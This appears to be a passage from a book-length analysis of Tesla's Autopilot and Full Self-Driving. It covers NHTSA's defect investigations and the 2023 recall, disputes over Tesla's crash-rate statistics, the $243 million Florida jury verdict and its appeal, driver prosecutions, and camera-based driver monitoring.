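By the summer of 2021, NHTSA had a pattern of crashes to examine in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles that had stopped to deal with earlier accidents.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened a new case on 13 August 2021. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021) lists eleven such crashes since January 2018, including the one with the fire truck in Culver City. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In every crash, Autopilot or its cruise control had been on as the car approached.

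### Drivers who passed the attention check

NHTSA asked Tesla and 12 other carmakers for data on their Level 2 systems. It added six crashes to its list and dropped one in which the parked vehicle had no lights on. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reports that where investigators had video of the 16 crashes, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed records survived from eleven of the cars. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the cars gave no attention warning before the final minute, and four gave none at all during their final stretch on Autopilot.

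The driver in the Mountain View crash had satisfied the torque sensor while probably playing a game. These records suggest that the problem was common. Meeting the car's requirements had not kept these drivers watching the road.

Investigators also examined 106 crashes of other kinds. In about half, the driver failed to respond or responded ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be use of the system in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as snow, poor visibility or roads with cross traffic. Car logs from 43 of the crashes showed that 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before the crash. This is weaker evidence than the eleven emergency-scene records, because some drivers may have grabbed the wheel in alarm.

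### Sorting 956 crashes

By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the review. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied video, data recorders and car logs in depth. The other 510 came from the following year's reports under the Standing General Order, a 2021 rule that requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions and had video and logs for only some of them.

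| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver unknowingly switched off Autosteer | 111 | None listed |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
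| Set aside: test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | None listed |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The total of 29 fatal crashes includes 16 that NHTSA set aside, in some cases because another driver was to blame or Autopilot was not fully on. The agency based its case against Autopilot on the other 13, which were frontal crashes that killed 14 people. But 13 is a minimum, because Autopilot may also have contributed to some of the four fatal crashes that investigators knew too little about.

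The first three rows of the table add up to 467 crashes, roughly half of those reviewed. NHTSA found the same patterns across all Tesla models and hardware versions.

### Hazards in plain view

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
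| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds. Britain's Highway Code gives 96 metres as the typical stopping distance from that speed, including the distance covered while the driver reacts. Many of these drivers could therefore have stopped with room to spare.

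In the 135 crashes for which records showed the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

In one of the fatal crashes, in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The crash was much like the one at Williston seven years earlier.

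These figures leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash, so they cannot show how often Autopilot users fail to notice a hazard. Any set of crashes would also include some late braking, with or without automation, and NHTSA published no matching figures for Teslas driven by hand. The 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more are harder to explain away, because a driver who is steering normally has to look at the road more often than that to stay in the lane.

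### Switching off the steering by accident

The 111 crashes in the third category began when a driver turned the wheel hard enough, or often enough, to cancel Autosteer. The cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody was steering and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

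Engineers call this mode confusion, meaning that a person is mistaken about what the automation is doing. The design made this mistake easy because drivers had to apply some torque to the wheel to prove they were there, but too much torque switched the automatic steering off. The cruise control kept running, so they didn't feel the car slow down, a cue that might have alerted them to the change.

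Bainbridge had advised in 1983 that automatic systems should fail obviously. A car that stops steering but maintains its speed does the reverse.

### Other carmakers and foreseeable misuse

NHTSA tested Autopilot against other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot had a weak check on the driver and could operate almost anywhere.

When a driver tried to adjust Autopilot's course by hand, the wheel resisted, and if the driver persisted, Autosteer switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed lane centring on their own. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. That fits Endsley and Kiris's experiment, in which people lost less awareness of the situation when they kept some control over each decision.

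NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers generally chose words such as "assist" or "team". Courts later considered whether the name was misleading.

All of this supported a finding of foreseeable misuse, which is incorrect use that a maker could expect from how a product is designed or presented. A stepladder maker, for example, knows that some people will stand on the top step despite the warning label, and can design the ladder accordingly. NHTSA had argued in 2022 that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable. When it closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, its *ODI Resume* (2024) recorded at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

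The agency had thus moved from the narrow test it applied in 2017 to the NTSB's broader one.

Tesla's objection deserves some weight, because every car would be defective if predictable misuse, such as speeding or texting, counted as a defect. NHTSA's comparison with other makers partly answers this by showing that a Level 2 system could include stronger safeguards and still sell. But NHTSA compared designs, and did not publish crash rates showing that drivers of the other cars had fewer accidents per mile.

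### The December 2023 recall

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in October 2023. After nearly two months of meetings, Tesla agreed to recall all 2,031,220 cars it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that in certain circumstances the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was conducting the recall to resolve the investigation.

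Tesla sent the remedy to the cars remotely as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) matches the update's five parts to the problems they were meant to solve.

| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Drivers did not realise they had cancelled Autosteer | An optional setting under which overriding the steering also turns off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
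| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car could use a cabin camera |
| Alerts were hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

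Most of these changes made warnings larger, earlier or more frequent. In Skitka's experiments, a "Verify" label on every message had no effect, so there was reason to doubt that larger text would help much. The suspension was more promising because it penalized drivers for ignoring the warnings. A driver who kept enough torque on the wheel could still avoid suspension, at least in a car without a working cabin camera.

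The update also left Autosteer available off the highway, despite the NTSB's recommendation after Williston. Tesla only made its checks on drivers there stricter.

### The query into the recall

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another, called a recall query, to find out whether the remedy worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three original patterns had continued. None of the 20 involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the query.

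When NHTSA's engineers tested the software with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent mode confusion was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had meanwhile released two other updates, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

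Twenty crashes in four and a half months is a little over four a month, compared with about 18 a month in the last year of the main investigation, when NHTSA placed 216 crashes in the same three categories. These figures do not show that the recall caused the difference, because the count of 20 was preliminary, carmakers can take months to report a crash, and some cars did not yet have the update. A fair test needs the number of miles driven with and without the new software, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week.

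NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla's first response, in July 2024, is entirely confidential. In August the agency gave Tesla more time to submit part of the rest. CBT News still listed Autopilot as under investigation when it reported on a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving that NHTSA opened in October 2025. The query appears to remain open, with no published finding on whether the remedy reduced crashes.

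NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99 percent, had received Tesla's software update by the end of 2025. Few recalls that depend on garage visits reach that rate. But the figure doesn't measure what drivers did after the update, which is the subject of the query.

### The 40 percent figure

A separate dispute, over whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall, began with the report that closed NHTSA's first investigation in January 2017. The agency used Tesla's data to compare crashes in Teslas before and after they received Autosteer. It found 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles before and 0.8 after, a fall of almost 40 percent. Tesla cited the figure in its defence after the Mountain View crash.

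The comparison covered all driving after Autosteer was installed, whether or not anyone was using it, so it did not measure how safe Autopilot was in use. Incomplete mileage data was a bigger problem. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm in Maryland, sued to obtain the data and published an analysis in February 2019. Of 43,781 cars, only 5,714 had complete mileage for the periods before and after Autosteer was installed. In those cars, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after installation.

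A made-up example shows how missing miles can produce a false improvement. Suppose a fleet has eight crashes in ten million miles before an update and eight in ten million miles after it. If the records omit four million of the earlier miles, the rates look like this:

before = 8 / 6 = 1.33 crashes per million miles

after = 8 / 10 = 0.8 crashes per million miles

The update seems to have cut crashes by 40 percent, though nothing has changed.

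The 59 percent increase is not good evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, either. It is based only on cars with complete records, which were about an eighth of the total and may have differed from the others. The figure also still mixes miles driven with Autosteer on and off. NHTSA said in 2018 that its investigation did not assess how effective Autosteer was.

### Tesla's miles per crash

From 2018, Tesla published its own crash figures most quarters. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven on Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). Tesla put the US average at one crash per 702,000 miles. By these figures, a Tesla on Autopilot is about six times as safe as one driven without it and nine times as safe as the average car.

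Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, lists three main objections. Tesla counts only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or other restraint. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla owners also tend to be richer and drive newer cars than average, and both are associated with fewer crashes.

The difference in what counts as a crash could matter a great deal. NHTSA found that only 18 percent of the crashes reported to police involve an airbag. If Tesla's national average covers police-reported crashes in general, the average car would have an airbag crash only once in

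702,000 / 0.18 = 3.9 million miles

and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from nine times to about 1.6. This correction is probably too large, however. It would also make Teslas driven by hand about four times as likely to crash as the average car, which is hard to believe. Tesla's count includes crashes that only tightened the seat belts, and some of those may be mild enough that nobody calls the police.

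Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand avoids this problem, since the cars and the definition of a crash are the same. The roads are still different. Suppose that every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once per six million miles on highways and once per million miles in cities. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways, but only 30 percent of manual miles are, then the crashes per million miles are:

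Autopilot = 0.95 × 1/6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.21

manual = 0.30 × 1/6 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.75

In this example, Autopilot has no effect on safety, yet it would go 4.8 million miles between crashes and manual driving only 1.3 million. The shares are invented, but Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made a similar correction using real estimates of where Teslas are driven and who drives them, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

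Even on the same road, Autopilot miles and manual miles differ. A driver who sees roadworks ahead may switch Autopilot off, and any crash more than a few seconds later counts as manual driving. The Autopilot crash rate also measures the car and the driver together. A low rate may mean that the software seldom makes mistakes or that drivers are good at catching them, and looking away would be much more dangerous in the second case.

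Tesla's Autopilot figure was 7.08 million miles in the third quarter of 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, and it fell by about 10 percent over the next year. InsideEVs counted a third consecutive quarterly decline, and Electrek's *Tesla’s own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025) had already concluded from the second-quarter figures that Autopilot had become less safe. But critics who reject the numbers as evidence that Autopilot is safe can't use them to prove that it is getting worse, because the figure would also have fallen if owners had merely started using it on harder roads.

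### The same dispute over newer systems

Tesla has since published separate crash figures for Full Self-Driving, which are also disputed. In a letter about them, the Office of Senator Markey objected that Tesla had compared its own serious crashes with a national figure that included milder ones, although federal data on airbag crashes were available. The office also criticised Tesla for using the whole US fleet as a comparison, because that fleet is much older than the average Tesla.

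Another objection was that Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Five seconds is long enough to include the crashes at emergency scenes, where Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. But if a driver took over from a failing system six seconds before a crash and could not recover, the crash would be in the federal count and not in Tesla's.

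By contrast, the figures for Tesla's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in Austin, Texas, suggest that they crash more often than human drivers. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles between June 2025 and mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would be three or four over the same distance.

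This comparison has the same faults as the ones favorable to Tesla. The robotaxis drove in a city, their mileage is an estimate, and their crash reports include bumps that an ordinary driver might never report. Fourteen crashes is also a small sample, and given chance variation it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even one crash per 105,000 miles is much worse than Tesla's benchmark, so chance does not account for the gap.

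### Crashes missing from the records

All of these calculations depend on knowing about the crashes. Tesla learns of most serious crashes from a message the car sends over the mobile network, but the message doesn't get through if there is no signal or the impact destroys the antenna. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's system had never reported to the company, and it concluded that nobody, including Tesla, knows the actual crash rate.

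Tesla has better crash records than most of the other carmakers NHTSA questioned, which hear about a crash only when a customer complains or makes a claim. A simple count of reports will therefore overstate Tesla's share of crashes. NHTSA accepted this but thought it did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and the others. It gave more weight to the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

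Tesla's crash reporting to the government has also had gaps. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit after finding that Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Such delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to NHTSA's opening notice (2025). That October, NHTSA was still trying to determine whether Tesla had complied with the reporting rule, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

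The published records are also incomplete. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deadly crashes in federal filings in November 2026, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them. Outsiders often can't tell from such filings which system was on or what the driver was doing.

### What insurers found

Insurers' records do not depend on what a carmaker chooses to publish. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used insurance claims and police reports to study partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. In July 2024 they reported little evidence that it prevented crashes. Some cars with the systems did crash less often, but the Nissans' advantage was not concentrated on the fast highways where drivers would mostly have been using the feature,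 so something else about the cars was probably responsible. David Harkey, the Institute's president, said partial automation was a convenience, like power windows or heated seats.

The studies did not cover Autopilot. They also relied on whether a car had partial automation and had no data on whether it was on at the time of a crash. If owners used it for only a small part of their driving, even a large benefit or harm might not show in the totals. The findings are stronger evidence against confident claims that partial automation saves lives than for claims that it causes deaths.

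Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. The Institute has estimated that it roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the back of other vehicles. Wiener and Curry's distinction between automating control and automating monitoring may help explain the contrast. With emergency braking, the person drives and the system monitors for mistakes. Partial automation reverses these roles. Many new cars have both, so a carmaker that publishes one crash rate for the whole package may be attributing to partial automation a safety benefit that came from emergency braking.

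In research the Institute published in September 2024, 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They came to respond faster, so fewer warnings escalated. But as they learned how the system worked, they also did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. NHTSA might use the number of escalated warnings as one measure of the recall, but a fall in that number can mean that drivers have learned the timing of the alerts.

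In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade took a more favourable view of Tesla's newer system, announcing that it would charge about half its usual rate for miles driven on Full Self-Driving, using data from the cars. Lemonade will lose money if those miles are more dangerous than it expects, which makes its judgement more credible than an advertisement. But the discount is a pricing decision rather than a study, and Zillow also had its own money at stake when it overpaid for thousands of homes.

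## Who answers for a crash: courts and marketing rules, 2019 to 2026

A recall can change a car's software, but in the United States, juries, judges and prosecutors settle who was at fault in a crash and whether the people hurt are compensated. They have had to decide how much to blame a driver who agreed to supervise the car and then failed to.

Tesla says the driver is responsible. In a court filing about a crash in the Florida Keys, Tesla (2025) wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It argued that it had told the driver what the system could not do and what he had to do himself, and that nobody can build a foolproof car. It also argued that if juries punish carmakers when a reckless driver overrides a safety feature, carmakers will stop offering such features and more people will die.

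The people who sued Tesla over that crash accepted that the driver had been careless. They argued that a maker shares the blame if its product predictably encourages carelessness, can be used on roads it cannot handle, and comes with advertising that exaggerates its abilities.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo, about 100 miles. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight. Autopilot was on. Card Sound Road has two undivided lanes and few lights, so the car had limited its speed to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. This overrode the cruise control, but Autosteer kept steering.

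He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out facts that helped both sides. McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it neither sounded a warning nor braked. A message that the cruise control would not brake had appeared 66 seconds before the impact. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before the impact,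 when Autopilot shut itself off. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

McGee testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he wrongly thought the car would not hit a parked vehicle if he failed to stop.

### Design, warnings and advertising

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed a jury to consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The first test, known as consumer expectations, covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, so a driver who ignored the manual does not automatically lose the claim.

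The plaintiffs' best argument was that the car let McGee use Autosteer on Card Sound Road, which was outside the limits in Tesla's manual. The car had also detected that this was not a highway, since it had capped his speed at 45 mph. Tesla evidently had enough information to have switched Autosteer off as well.

The plaintiffs also criticized how the car monitored its driver. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore argued that a one-week suspension, like the one Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall, would have prevented the crash.

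Tesla called this speculation, and Moore's support for it was weak. He based his view that suspensions change behaviour partly on conversations with Tesla owners, and he conceded that the timing of McGee's strikeouts would have been different under another rule. The 23 strikeouts are much better evidence that McGee's misuse was foreseeable, because Tesla's own system had recorded the misuse.

The plaintiffs' third complaint was that the car did not brake for hazards outside its lane. This was their weakest complaint because Tesla said no car sold in 2019 could do this, and Moore had never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated.

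The advertising evidence was striking but hard to connect to McGee. In a video, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's statements, although he had probably watched other videos that showed people driving hands-free. Bloom dismissed a separate negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

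The experts also admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to exclude this possibility. They had to show that Autopilot's design was a substantial cause of the crash, but not that it was the only one. Without Autosteer, a driver who bends down to search the floor risks drifting out of the lane, which gives them a reason to look up.

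### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay only its share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they do not have to match a defendant's share of the fault. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

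### Why earlier juries sided with Tesla

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In the first, a Los Angeles driver sued after her Model S swerved into a kerb on a city street. Tesla told owners in the manual not to use Autosteer on city streets. Jurors who spoke to Reuters said that Tesla had warned her clearly and that distraction was to blame. In the second, a Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles in 2019 and hit a tree, killing the driver and injuring two passengers. The driver had been drinking, and it was uncertain whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

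The Florida plaintiffs lost their manufacturing defect claim before trial because they had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's design. They won by arguing that the car had behaved as designed and that the design was unsafe.

Benavides was also the first of these cases to involve a third party, according to Marquette Law School. A driver who sues has accepted Tesla's notice and ignored it, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to supervise anything, so McGee's promise to pay attention could not count against them in court.

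Other cases never reached a jury. The family of the driver killed at Mountain View settled with Tesla on the eve of trial.

### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court has several options besides upholding or reversing the whole judgment.

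| Possible outcome | What Tesla would pay |
| --- | --- |
| The judgment stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of compensation | About $170 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as that share | About $85 million |
| No punitive damages | About $43 million |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing |

Tesla also wants the compensatory damages reduced, which would bring its share down to $23 million. The two sides have disputed the cap on punitive damages since the verdict. Michigan Public (2025) reported that they had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but disagreed about whether that meant Tesla's share or the full $129 million. The plaintiffs use the full amount, which would set the cap at $387 million, too high to have any effect.

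The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), a state appeals court applied that standard to a lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash, which happened eight weeks before the one in Key Largo. The court did not allow the driver's estate to seek punitive damages. It found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings.

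Bloom declined to follow that decision. She said her case had a fuller record, with evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and that its competitors had avoided it. She gave particular weight to the NTSB's recommendation, made after the Williston crash, that Tesla restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. But the estate in the Delray Beach case had also cited federal warnings and eight earlier crashes, so the appeals court may not find the two cases as different as Bloom did.

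Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for driver-assistance systems had died in committee that March. The Washington Legal Foundation objected to punishing Tesla when the jury had held the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The jury's division of blame does not settle whether Tesla should be punished, because a company can act recklessly and still cause less than half of the harm.

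Under Florida law, a design is judged by what was possible when the product was made. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that limits on where Autopilot could run, camera monitoring, and braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019, and that the last of these could make cars brake for things that were not there.

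The objection about braking is reasonable, but the other two features were already on sale in Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was introduced in 2017, monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped, divided highways. Buyers may not have expected these features in a Tesla, as the brief contends, but the plaintiffs could also win by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. The difference between the three features matters because Tesla argues it should get a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked enough evidence.

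The victims' side replied in September, arguing that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A week later, Curley (2026) reported that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers had answered the point about innovation by arguing that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

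Either effect is possible, depending on what a maker would have to change. Switching Autosteer off on rural roads requires little invention, so damages for failing to do it are unlikely to hold back research, but damages for omitting a feature that no competitor has might well do so.

On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, according to Curley (2026), and the appeal remained undecided.

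### Prosecuting the person at the wheel

On 29 December 2019, a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Los Angeles prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. This was probably the first felony case in the United States against someone using a widely sold partial-automation system. The driver pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

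The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

In March 2024, a Ford using the company's BlueCruise system hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed two men. Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver that September with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. Because the driver was allegedly drunk, the case is a poor test of how the law treats a sober driver who trusted the car too much.

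### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish offered an explanation for such outcomes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

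One of Elish's main examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish emphasised that automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying and had then returned control to them at the worst moment. Bainbridge had described the same problem in 1983.

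The Tempe prosecution fits Elish's argument well. Uber had removed safeguards and supervised its operators poorly, but only the operator faced charges. Still, she and the Gardena driver had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" may suggest. She could have chosen not to look at her phone, and the Gardena driver could have braked for a red light, which Tesla did not claim Autopilot could detect at the time.

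Both the driver and the maker can be at fault. Defenders of the makers can reasonably say that any one of these drivers could have looked up, but a maker sells to hundreds of thousands of people, and the experiments on complacency give it good reason to expect that some of them won't. The need to choose between the two arises mainly in criminal law, where prosecutors can point to one person's negligent act much more easily than to a crime spread across a company's design decisions.

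In a civil case, a jury can divide the blame. The Florida jury assigned most of it to McGee but still held Tesla partly liable for the design, so the crumple zone did not protect the company. If the Eleventh Circuit finds Tesla not liable, Elish's description will fit the case much better.

### The end of the Autopilot name

Advertising regulators can act without a crash. In 2021, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

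According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*, an administrative law judge ruled in December 2025 that calling the system "Autopilot" was misleading and violated California law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the term. Tesla complied and added wording to make clear that Full Self-Driving requires supervision. The DMV then dropped the threatened suspension.

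The evidence that the name "Autopilot" misleads people is stronger than the Florida trial suggested. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts there, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. But in 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on the names of five systems, without telling them who made each one. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33 percent for each of the other names.

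The survey measured the impressions of the general public, most of whom had never used the system. Owners learn more from driving the car, and McGee knew his was not self-driving. A better name may correct a buyer's first impression, but it is unlikely to prevent the complacency that develops over months of trouble-free trips.

Buyers have also sued Tesla over its promises of self-driving. In August 2026 Tesla asked another federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a class, arguing that nobody could prove every class member had seen the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

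In January 2026 Tesla went further than California required and stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. At about the same time, it replaced the $8,000 one-time price of Full Self-Driving with a $99-a-month subscription. As Electrek noted, these changes steered customers towards the more expensive system, which drives on city streets as well as highways and still depends on the driver to catch its mistakes.

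## Camera monitoring, FSD and cars without drivers, 2021 to 2026

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, monitors the driver mainly with a cabin camera. The camera can detect which way a driver is facing, which Autopilot's older torque sensor could not. By 2024 several carmakers trusted their cameras enough to let drivers take both hands off the wheel on some highways. That year, two crashes of Ford cars with such a system killed three people.

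### How a camera checks a driver

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must still watch the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) describes how the system monitored drivers in 2024. A camera on top of the steering column filmed the driver's face, and software estimated gaze direction from the eyes and head position. Ford divided what the driver might look at into zones, including the windscreen, instrument panel, central touchscreen, side windows and footwells. Only looking at the windscreen zone counted as attention to the road.

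When the driver looks away from the windscreen for five seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at that panel, the chime comes three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a warning they can feel, then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

Some systems also have a lockout, which makes the feature unavailable after a driver ignores several warnings. The week-long suspension in Tesla's 2023 recall is an example. Lockouts are meant for drivers who have learned to put up with the alerts.

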